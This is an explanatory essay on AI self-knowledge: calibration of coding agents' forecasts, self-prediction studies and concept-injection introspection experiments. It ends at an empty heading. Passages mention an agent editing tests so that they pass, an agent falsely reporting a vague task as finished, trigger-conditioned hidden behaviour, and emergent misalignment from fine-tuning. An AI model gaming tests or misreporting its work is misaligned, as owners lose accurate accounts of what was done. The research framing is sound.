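If a system states how likely it is to complete each task, researchers can measure two separate abilities. The first is calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. A well-calibrated system completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. The second is ranking tasks by how likely it is to complete them. Researchers measure this with AUROC, which here is the chance that the system gave higher confidence to a random success than to a random failure.

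Suppose the coding agent gave these estimates before ten earlier jobs for the shop:

| Job | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a spelling mistake | 98% | Success |
| Change the currency symbol | 96% | Success |
| Resize the product photos | 94% | Failure |
| Add a field for discount codes | 92% | Success |
| Speed up the search | 90% | Failure |
| Add gift cards | 88% | Success |
| Fix a rounding error in the tax | 85% | Failure |
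| Import orders from an old database | 82% | Failure |
| Connect the shop to a courier's system | 78% | Failure |
| Connect the shop to an accounting service | 77% | Failure |

The agent's average confidence was 88%, but it completed only 40% of the jobs, so it was overconfident by 48 percentage points.

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one success and one failure, in which the success had the higher confidence. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The spelling mistake and the currency symbol rank above all six failures, the discount codes above five and the gift cards above four. That makes 21 of 24 pairs, or 0.875, which is good.

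Subtracting 48 points from every estimate would make the average correct and leave the AUROC unchanged. An agent that gave every job 40% would also have the right average, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and it couldn't help the owner choose which jobs to hand over. The overconfident agent can help with that choice, because it completes three of the four jobs it is most confident about.

Researchers often summarise miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the estimates into bands, such as 80 to 90%, and measure the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. For the ten jobs, the error is 0.48.

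### Forecasts on 1,140 coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measured overconfidence and AUROC in models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results are for models at least a year old.

The researchers showed each system 1,140 short Python tasks and asked how likely it was to solve each one in a single attempt. The systems attempted the tasks in separate runs. Systems that could write a reasoning trace had to respond without one, because they might otherwise have solved the task before giving their forecast.

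Every system overestimated its success, even though the prompt warned that failing a task it had said it could solve would be a very serious mistake. Most systems did better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to solve them. More capable systems were not generally less overconfident or better at ranking, except among Claude models, where the stronger ones were less overconfident and seemed to rank tasks better. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

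### One-dollar contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested how confidence affects decisions by offering the systems nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining was free. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the context window.

If a system has a probability *p* of solving the task, its expected profit from accepting is

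*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1

This is positive when *p* is above 0.5. A system that estimates its chance at 80% for each of the nine tasks expects to make 60 cents per task, so it accepts them all and expects to make $5.40. But the researchers chose tasks that a system had only a 50% chance of solving, so its actual expected earnings per task are 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. Each decision is rational given the estimate, but the system earns nothing on average. A system that could perfectly predict its success would accept only the tasks it could solve and make $4.50 on average.

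The researchers drew half of the tasks from those that all the systems had solved and half from those that none had. They ran 512 trials, one for each possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks (2⁹ = 512). Much as in the example, GPT-4.1's confidence hardly changed despite its failures, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also remained overconfident, but by the fifth contract it accepted only about half of the offers, and its profit rose. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved most clearly, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets.

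Declining half of the contracts at random would not have helped, because half of the remaining tasks would still be unsolvable. Sonnet 3.5 must therefore have declined more of the tasks it would have failed than of those it would have solved. Its AUROC did not improve over the nine contracts, so it could already rank the tasks to some extent by how likely it was to solve them, but it had accepted too many for this ability to help.

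The system's stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues explain this by risk aversion. They found that all the systems required better than even odds of success before accepting a task. If a system accepts only tasks it rates above 80%, a drop in confidence from 85% to 75% is enough to change its decision.

The researchers also found that the systems' decisions mostly followed their stated probabilities, and take this as evidence that the systems report their confidence reliably. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the systems wrote each probability just before the decision, in the same reply, and may have chosen a decision to fit the number. The researchers also told the systems in the prompt to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. So the systems that improved were following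 advice, and might not have learned from their failures without it.

### Confidence during a long job

Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent's forecasts improve once it has read the code and seen some tests fail. They ran ten systems on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix issues in existing software projects. Each system could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

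For most systems, the forecasts did not improve. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, so their AUROC improved at first. But their confidence on the other tasks slowly rose as well, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Systems with reasoning traces did no better than those without.

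Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer systems on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent did the work, and other agents running the same language model estimated its chance of success. Some made their estimate before the work began, after looking through the code. Others reviewed the finished patch (the proposed code change) and either judged directly whether it was correct or looked for bugs first.

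| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

After an ordinary review, Gemini predicted 77% success when the actual rate was 22%. Seeing the patch did not help the agents rank the tasks either. Their AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 after an ordinary review, although 100 tasks are too few to establish a real drop. One agent predicted a 45% chance of success before the work because the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser would be hard to find. After seeing a patch whose "logic seems sound", the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

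The models' overconfidence can't come mainly from favouring their own work. In a smaller test, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches.

Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through a task to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. Its confidence fell on the tasks it completed as well as on those it failed, so an engineer could not have used the drop to decide which runs to stop.

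Telling a reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points but cost more than twice as much as an ordinary review. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail.

However, looking for bugs lowered GPT's confidence by almost the same amount for patches that worked (11 points) as for those that failed (12 points), so GPT became more pessimistic without getting better at recognising bad patches. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction of the ordinary estimates reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 after looking for bugs. In Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more for the failed patches, as expected if the reviewers were finding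 real faults, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that agents were overconfident. Halfway through long tasks, they put their chance of success at 77% on average but succeeded 31% of the time. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%, still about twice the success rate.

*Blind Spots* (2026) had AI systems forecast their success on two collections of command-line tasks before taking their first action. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points on one collection and 15 on the other, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All the systems lowered their forecasts on the harder collection, evidently detecting that the tasks were harder, but by less than their success fell.

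### Training an agent to predict failure

Developers could also reward accurate forecasts during training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, in three simulated environments: household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). With each action, the agent stated its confidence *c* that the whole attempt would succeed. In the basic version of the method, each of these statements earned a reward of

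1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. This formula, based on the Brier score, gives the highest average reward for stating the true probability. If the agent's real chance is 20%, a confidence of 20% earns 0.84 on average, while a confidence of 90% earns 0.35.

The AUROC of the agent's confidence was close to 0.5 before training on recorded attempts, and rose to 0.68 in ALFWorld, 0.72 in TextWorld and 0.85 in WebShop afterward. But an agent can get a good AUROC just by becoming less confident as an attempt goes on, because failed attempts usually last longer and so most late steps belong to failures. In live ALFWorld runs, the untrained agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts, but these contained only 6% of the steps.

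Hathidara therefore compared the agent's confidence with a depth-only baseline, a rule that uses only the step number and gives each step a lower score than the one before. This rule did at least as well as the trained agents over all the steps in live ALFWorld runs, but no better than guessing over the first three. Those early steps are therefore a better test of whether the agent can predict failure. On them, live training raised the AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward.

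The improvement came mainly from recognising which tasks the agent would fail. When Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same ALFWorld task, training made no clear difference to the early AUROC, which was 0.61 before and between 0.59 and 0.66 after. In TextWorld, the agent got better at telling such attempts apart in the first few steps, but not over the whole attempt. So a method like this could help an owner decide which jobs to give an agent, but would be less useful for noticing that a job has started to go wrong.

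Calibration improved much more than ranking, with the calibration error in ALFWorld falling from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success is rare, as its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A system that always states the average success rate has a calibration error near zero, even though it cannot distinguish one task from another.

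The training left the agent's success rate in ALFWorld almost unchanged. This matters because a system can also make its forecasts accurate by getting worse at the work. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of teaching language models to judge their abilities while keeping those abilities intact. Reinforcement learning with checkable results best balanced these two goals, and the models' skill at judging their abilities carried over to tasks unlike those in training.

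### Guessing instead of declining

A system may also estimate its chances well and still answer when they are low. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests encourage this, because a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer. Its test, a large set of factual questions, subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and doesn't penalise declining. The arithmetic is the same as for the contracts. An answer with a probability *p* of being right scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so a system should decline when its chance is below 50%.

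The company Artificial Analysis runs this test on current systems. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the system didn't answer correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the rate in November was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (at medium effort) had the lowest rates, at 4%.

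A system can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a system that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Conversely, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the highest net score, 67, which implies that it answers about 12% wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% that it doesn't get right, so it often guesses when it can't answer correctly, but there are few such questions.

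Researchers also can't tell from the rate why a system guesses. The system may be overconfident, or it may put its chance of being right at 30% and answer because people usually prefer an answer. To tell which, researchers would also have to ask the system how confident it is.

### Answering "can you do this?"

A useful answer to the shop's owner starts by stating the task specifically enough that the owner and the agent would later agree on whether the agent had done it. "Move every payment and refund to the new library, with all the refund tests passing" is specific enough, but "update the payment code" is so vague that the agent could falsely report it as finished.

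The answer also needs a track record, taken from a log. The agent completed four of the ten jobs in the table, but it failed both jobs that connected the shop to another company's service, the ones most similar to the payment library. Ten jobs are also so few that, by the usual 95% standard, four successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

An agent's track record applies only under similar conditions. Barkan and colleagues allowed one attempt at each short task and no reasoning trace, but an agent that can run tests and try again may do much better. If the company switches to another language model, the old record may no longer apply. The agent also needs the payment provider's password for this job.

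Finally, the agent should state how uncertain its answer is. Software can help it estimate this by looking up how often the agent succeeded when it stated a similar confidence before, much as the statistical correction did for GPT's reviews.

The agent might then tell the owner: "I can change the code and run the tests, but I can't try a real refund without the provider's password. I have completed four of ten jobs on this shop, but neither of the two that involved another company's service. With the password, I think I'd have about a 30% chance of moving all payments and refunds, and the refunds are most likely to fail."

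## Predicting and describing its own learned behaviour

The shop's owner might ask the coding agent, "If I gave you this failing refund test, would you first change the code or the test?" and then check the answer by giving the agent the test. The owner might also ask, "Do you tend to change tests to make them pass?" No single run can confirm the answer to this second question, because it is about a tendency across many jobs.

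Self-prediction means stating in advance what one would output for a particular prompt, or some property of that output. An agent can also be asked to describe a disposition it acquired in training. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) suggests why this may be harder. A network that reads a failing software test may already compute its response to it, and could learn to report that response. But it never computes how often it edits tests across hundreds of projects, because that frequency results only from how its weights respond to each case.

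### Training a system to predict itself

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked language models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts. One question asked for the second character of the model's response if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The questions asked for a property because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the hypothetical and just continue the sentence. Other questions asked whether the model would give an even number, or choose the option that makes more money. The models had to answer without a reasoning trace.

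For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the same kind of evidence. With Llama 70B as the target, the experiment went as follows:

1. They recorded Llama's responses to prompts from six datasets.
2. They fine-tuned Llama on 30,000 questions about its own responses, with the right answers.
3. Because this training slightly changed how Llama responds, they recorded the new responses and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about those.
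4. Both models predicted the trained Llama's responses to prompts from six other datasets.

They also did this with the roles reversed.

| Target | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being more capable overall. More examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

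Without the training, the models predicted their own behaviour poorly. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always given the most common answer to each kind of question.

Another experiment tested whether GPT-4o had merely memorised facts about itself. After the self-prediction training, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new questions about itself. This also changed how it responded to other prompts. On prompts where its response had changed, its predictions matched the new response 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. A model that relied on memorised facts should have kept predicting its old responses.

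Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with some layers working out "Fuji" and later layers picking out its second letter. The researchers didn't look inside the networks to check.

### Where the advantage disappears

Self-simulation would explain one group of failures. When the models had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A network may be able to work out one word before it answers, but probably not a whole review.

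Length doesn't explain the other failures. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, did slightly better, at 76.5%. Training models to predict their own behaviour also brought no consistent improvement on most of the Situational Awareness Dataset, and didn't clearly help them coordinate with copies of themselves.

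Later studies tested predictions that a user might need. In Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, models predict, among other things, whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a simple maths problem, and both predicted that their answer would stay the same if a short misleading statement were inserted. After the researchers inserted the statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten.

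In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that it would use one of Python's common built-in functions in a short program, because it considered calling `max()` the "idiomatic" choice. It did so in one of five attempts, so the estimate was a poor prediction of its own behaviour, though a sensible guess about how programmers write such code.

Zeng and colleagues then trained models from three families on questions of this kind, and the models' predictions improved. But a trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. In one task, Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model could. *Would this change your answer?*, which also compared small Qwen and Llama models, found no such advantage.

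*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped outside models predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families did, even when those models were stronger. Part of the advantage may come from the model's reasoning trace, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one, also had the advantage.

### Judgements about grammar

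Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models without any special training. They used pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other isn't, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the network gives to the two sentences:

*Δ*direct = log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂)

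The other measure, *Δ*asked, uses questions such as which sentence is better English, and compares the probabilities of the two possible answers in the same way.

If model A uses its own probabilities when it answers, its *Δ*asked should match its own *Δ*direct better than model B's. But this could also happen without such access, because A's probabilities differ from B's and A's answers reflect what A has learned. Song and colleagues therefore checked whether each model's *Δ*asked matched its own *Δ*direct better than the similarity between models would predict. They included very similar models, versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start training.

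The researchers found no additional advantage, because a model's answers correlated about as strongly with a nearly identical model's probabilities as with its own. Even the correlation with its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The result was the same when models had to choose which of two words was more likely to come next, including in nonsense sentences with no right answer.

Most of the models were good at grammar by both measures, so the low correlations don't mean they misunderstood the questions. They apparently use partly different knowledge to write a grammatical sentence and to answer a question about one.

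These findings are compatible with Binder's, since Binder's models also did poorly before training. But they raise a problem for the comparison between GPT-4o and Llama. The two models come from different companies and differ in many ways, so Llama may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o does only because the experiment included no other model that closely resembles Llama.

### Explaining its own activations

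In one comparison in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models, including a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, to describe patterns in Llama-3.1-8B's activations. For example, if a pattern is strong at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The explaining model received the pattern itself as input.

The table shows two scores out of 100. One measures how well the descriptions of new patterns match reference descriptions, and the other how well descriptions of whole activations predict where the network is active.

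| Explaining model | Match with reference | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B, the target model, also needed less training data than Qwen. With 0.8% of the data, it reached 71 to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24 to 66% of its own.

Li and colleagues interpret these results as privileged access, but Llama-3-8B, the previous version, explained the target just as well. They also found that explanations are better when the two networks' activations are more similar. The researchers supplied the activations, so the model only had to interpret a pattern in a format that it and its predecessor evidently share, and didn't have to find out anything about its own state.

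Their experiment with hints is better evidence because it doesn't supply any activations. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and the explaining models had to predict what would happen to its answer if the hint were removed. After training, Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. This experiment had no nearly identical model to compare with Qwen.

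### From self-prediction to privileged access

The argument that self-prediction shows privileged access can be set out like this:

1. After training on the same evidence about the target's behaviour, the target predicts its own new responses better than another model does.
2. The other model is at least as good at learning from such evidence.
3. The target's advantage doesn't come merely from its resemblance to the model whose behaviour it predicts.
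4. So the target uses information about itself that the other model can't get from the evidence.

The first premise is true for Binder's short responses and for Qwen's hints, but false for "Are you sure?" and for many of the questions in later studies. Where it is false, general knowledge may be enough to predict the behaviour. For example, anyone who knows that chatbots often give in to pushback can predict a good deal about Llama. Binder's experiment supports the second premise well, because GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did.

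The third premise is the weakest, because a language model could predict its own behaviour well through resemblance alone, without any access to its internal states. A cook who has tasted 50 of a colleague's soups, and who trained in the same kitchen, can predict well how much salt the colleague will add to a new soup by imagining making it, without knowing the colleague's thoughts. A model is in an even better position to predict itself this way, because it is exactly like itself. To separate resemblance from access, researchers would have to train a nearly identical model on the original model's behaviour and test whether the original still predicts its own behaviour more accurately.

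Binder's experiment with changed behaviour partly answers this objection. The changed GPT-4o's predictions matched its own new responses better than they matched the responses of the earlier GPT-4o, a close relative. This suggests that the predictions depend on the current network. Self-simulation would produce the same result, though, since changing the network also changes the simulation.

Lindsey concludes that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that the experiments don't show any awareness of their own processing. This seems right. A model that works out "Fuji" and takes the second letter is using its own network in a way that GPT-4o can't, so it has privileged access in a narrow sense. But it doesn't have to observe itself to do this, any more than a person does when they find out what they would say by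 silently saying it.

### Naming a disposition acquired in training

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied dispositions that they had trained into models. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the training examples showed a model consistently choosing the riskier of two options but never labelled either option as risky. When the researchers later asked the trained model about itself, it could describe itself as risk-seeking. Models trained to write insecure code could likewise describe their code as insecure.

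The training examples contained no such descriptions, so the models can't have copied them. However, the training may have changed the models' choices and self-descriptions together, without the models learning anything by examining themselves.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in Gemma 3 12B. They trained only a single bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations at one layer for every prompt, whereas fine-tuning normally changes many weights. The model still described itself as risky or safe at least as accurately as after ordinary fine-tuning. In a model trained to choose safely, they found that ordinary fine-tuning had also added something close to a fixed vector. The words most strongly associated with it included "cautious", "lowering" and terms for reduction in Chinese and Kannada.

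Gemma presumably had a representation of caution before the training. Pushing the activations towards it makes the model choose safer options and makes it more likely to call itself cautious. The same change produces both the behaviour and the self-description, so the description is accurate even if the model hasn't noticed how it chooses.

This explanation doesn't cover all of Betley and colleagues' results. They also trained models to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, and some of these models could report having this hidden condition. Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce this self-report with a bias vector or with ordinary fine-tuning, so they couldn't test what causes it. The bias vector did make the model take risks only after the trigger.

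In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, and then trained it again to reverse the effect. The model rated itself as more harmful after the first step than before it or after the second. A general push towards harmfulness, rather than self-awareness, might also explain these ratings. According to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), models that haven't been trained to describe their own learned behaviour do so unreliably.

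### Reporting decision weights

A push towards caution could make a model call itself cautious, but it couldn't supply a list of unrelated numbers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to make decisions for 100 characters with random preferences. Macbeth, for instance, is choosing a flat. Each flat has five attributes, such as ceiling height, with values *o*₁ to *o*₅ on a common scale, and Macbeth picks the one with the higher total:

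*U* = *w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + … + *w*₅*o*₅

The researchers drew each weight *w* at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them. They showed the models 50 choices per character but never the weights. They then had the models make new choices, used these to calculate the weights the models were actually using, and asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights. The table shows the correlation between the stated and actual weights.

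| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the original model, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The highest correlation that anyone has found for people describing their own decisions is about 0.80.

The further training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models now chose by their own idea of what such a character would like. Another model could often guess that most people prefer high ceilings, and the study did not test how well another model would guess. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect. Learning to choose for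 Macbeth may have taught them to describe Macbeth's taste without introspection.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) shows that a model can learn a behaviour without learning to describe it accurately. Qwen3 models of every size learned to choose according to the preferences they were trained on, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, learned to report those preferences well, and only late in training. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

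Between these two points, the information about preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model. Its reports were much more accurate than when they trained all the layers. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for later layers to put it into words.

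They also compared which parts of the trained additions to the network mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The overlap was greater in accurate reporters (average similarity 0.34) than in inaccurate ones (0.08). This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preferences as the choices.

### Dispositions that nobody trained on purpose

No researcher chose the coding agent's habits with tests, unlike Macbeth's taste in flats. Blandfort and Pawar studied ordinary dispositions like these with nine sets of behavioural tests and 12 language models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. One test measures, for each of many school and university subjects, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The researchers asked the models to predict these rates and calculated how well the predictions tracked the differences between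 situations.

| Information given to the model | Asked about "you" | Asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. When the models saw the exact questions, the average of other models' predictions about themselves was an even better guide to a given model's behaviour, with a correlation of 0.35. But when given only a description, models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to an objecting user.

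This task is harder than the one Betley's models faced. Training had given those models one strong tendency, which they only had to name, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's correlations depend on a model knowing where its tendency is stronger or weaker. In some of the tests, most of the variation was common to all the models, so self-knowledge could add little. But self-reports were also poor in tests where the models behaved very differently from one another.

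Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before it. Training on single prompts, as in Binder's experiment, improved predictions about single prompts but not about general tendencies. An agent that has learned to predict its response to one failing test may therefore be unable to say how often it edits tests.

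Showing a model its measured behaviour in other situations raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when given the same record of that model's behaviour. The shop's owner could give the coding agent's old transcripts to a different system and ask it to count the edited tests.

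## Introspection on present internal states

While the coding agent rewrites the refund code, the shop's owner might ask which part it is least sure about. This question is about the agent's present state, so the owner can't answer it by counting edited tests in old transcripts, which shows the agent's habits. The agent could introspect, meaning that it forms its report through a process that depends on its present state. It could also guess from the code, as any programmer could, and the two answers might read the same.

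### Competing definitions

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a lenient definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They apply this definition to two answers from Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and, when describing its creative process, said it had "read the poem aloud several times". Comșa and Shanahan don't count this as introspection, since Gemini was most likely imitating what people write about their poems.

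The second example is the temperature guess mentioned earlier, in which Gemini used a sentence it had written to judge how randomly it was picking tokens. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan accept this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer.

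In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that a self-report can be correct, and caused by the state it describes, without being introspective. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake up. You correctly say that you have a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but you haven't introspected. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process must be more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. They limit the outsider's computation because an engineer with enough computing power might be able to read almost any internal state.

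Their evidence includes the finding, already described, that systems usually call their temperature "low" after being asked for a factual sentence and have no advantage in judging their own text. After being asked for a "crazy" sentence, systems answered "high" nearly every time, whatever the temperature was.

Suppose a user asks a system running at a high temperature to write a crazy sentence and then say whether its temperature is high or low. The answer "high" is right, but the system would have given it at a low temperature too, so it fails even the lenient definition. If the user asks for a sentence without saying it should be crazy, the temperature may determine the answer. That answer passes the lenient definition but not the stricter one, because anyone who reads the sentence can make the same guess. A system might pass both by using the probabilities it computed for its own words,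 which an outsider with only the text doesn't have. Song and colleagues found no sign that systems do this.

The stricter definition is more useful to the shop's owner, because the agent's own report would add nothing if another system could judge the agent's uncertainty equally well from the code.

Lindsey also prefers the stricter definition and sets four conditions. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and this dependence must not run through text the system has already written. Finally, the system must represent the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that make a system output "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because the stimulation makes that word likely. The answer is accurate, but it fails the fourth condition because the system did not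 represent the state as its own before answering.

All these definitions start from a human ability. In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) instead ask how an engineer might add introspection to a simple mind that has perceptions, beliefs and desires but no information about those states. They count as introspection any process that represents the system's current mental states in a way it can use to control its ongoing behaviour.

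The engineer could make the device depend on the mental state directly, as the mercury in a thermometer depends on heat, or through many steps, as a weather app does. Its output could resemble a belief or a bare sensation, and the rest of the mind might or might not be able to change how the device works. Gemini's guess about its temperature would be at the indirect end, if a temperature setting counts as a mental state at all. At the direct end, a system might sense that something is unusual without knowing what it is. This possibility matters for the main experiments on language models.

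### Concept injection

To check a report about an internal state, researchers have to know what the state is. Lindsey's solution, which also underlies the "bread" prefill experiment, is to put a known state there:

1. Ask Claude to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for other words. The difference, *v*, is the pattern for bread.

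2. Start an exchange that has nothing to do with bread. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about.

3. From just before the question until the end of the answer, add the pattern to the activations *h* at that layer, where *α* is the strength of the injection:

   *h*′ = *h* + *αv*

4. Ask the same question without an injection and compare the answers.

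Lindsey tested whether models could detect and name injected concepts, using 50 words as the concepts. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

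The best layer for injection was about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the success rate dropped sharply on either side of it. Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. With weaker injections, Claude usually reported nothing. With stronger ones, the answer became about the concept itself. For example, injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me".

Injecting a concept into a model's activations makes the model talk about that concept, so it matters when the model reports the injection. In one trial with "amphitheaters", Claude first denied detecting anything, then described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that this was odd. By that point, any reader could have seen that something was wrong. But if Claude reports an injection before the concept has influenced the visible text, it can't have inferred the injection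 from its own words, so the report must depend on its activations. Naming the concept afterwards is less impressive, since the injected pattern makes the word more likely.

Claude may report an injection only because this lets it bring up the concept. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited Claude to talk about any concept it liked if it detected no injection. Claude still detected 18% of 50 injections.

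### A push towards "yes"

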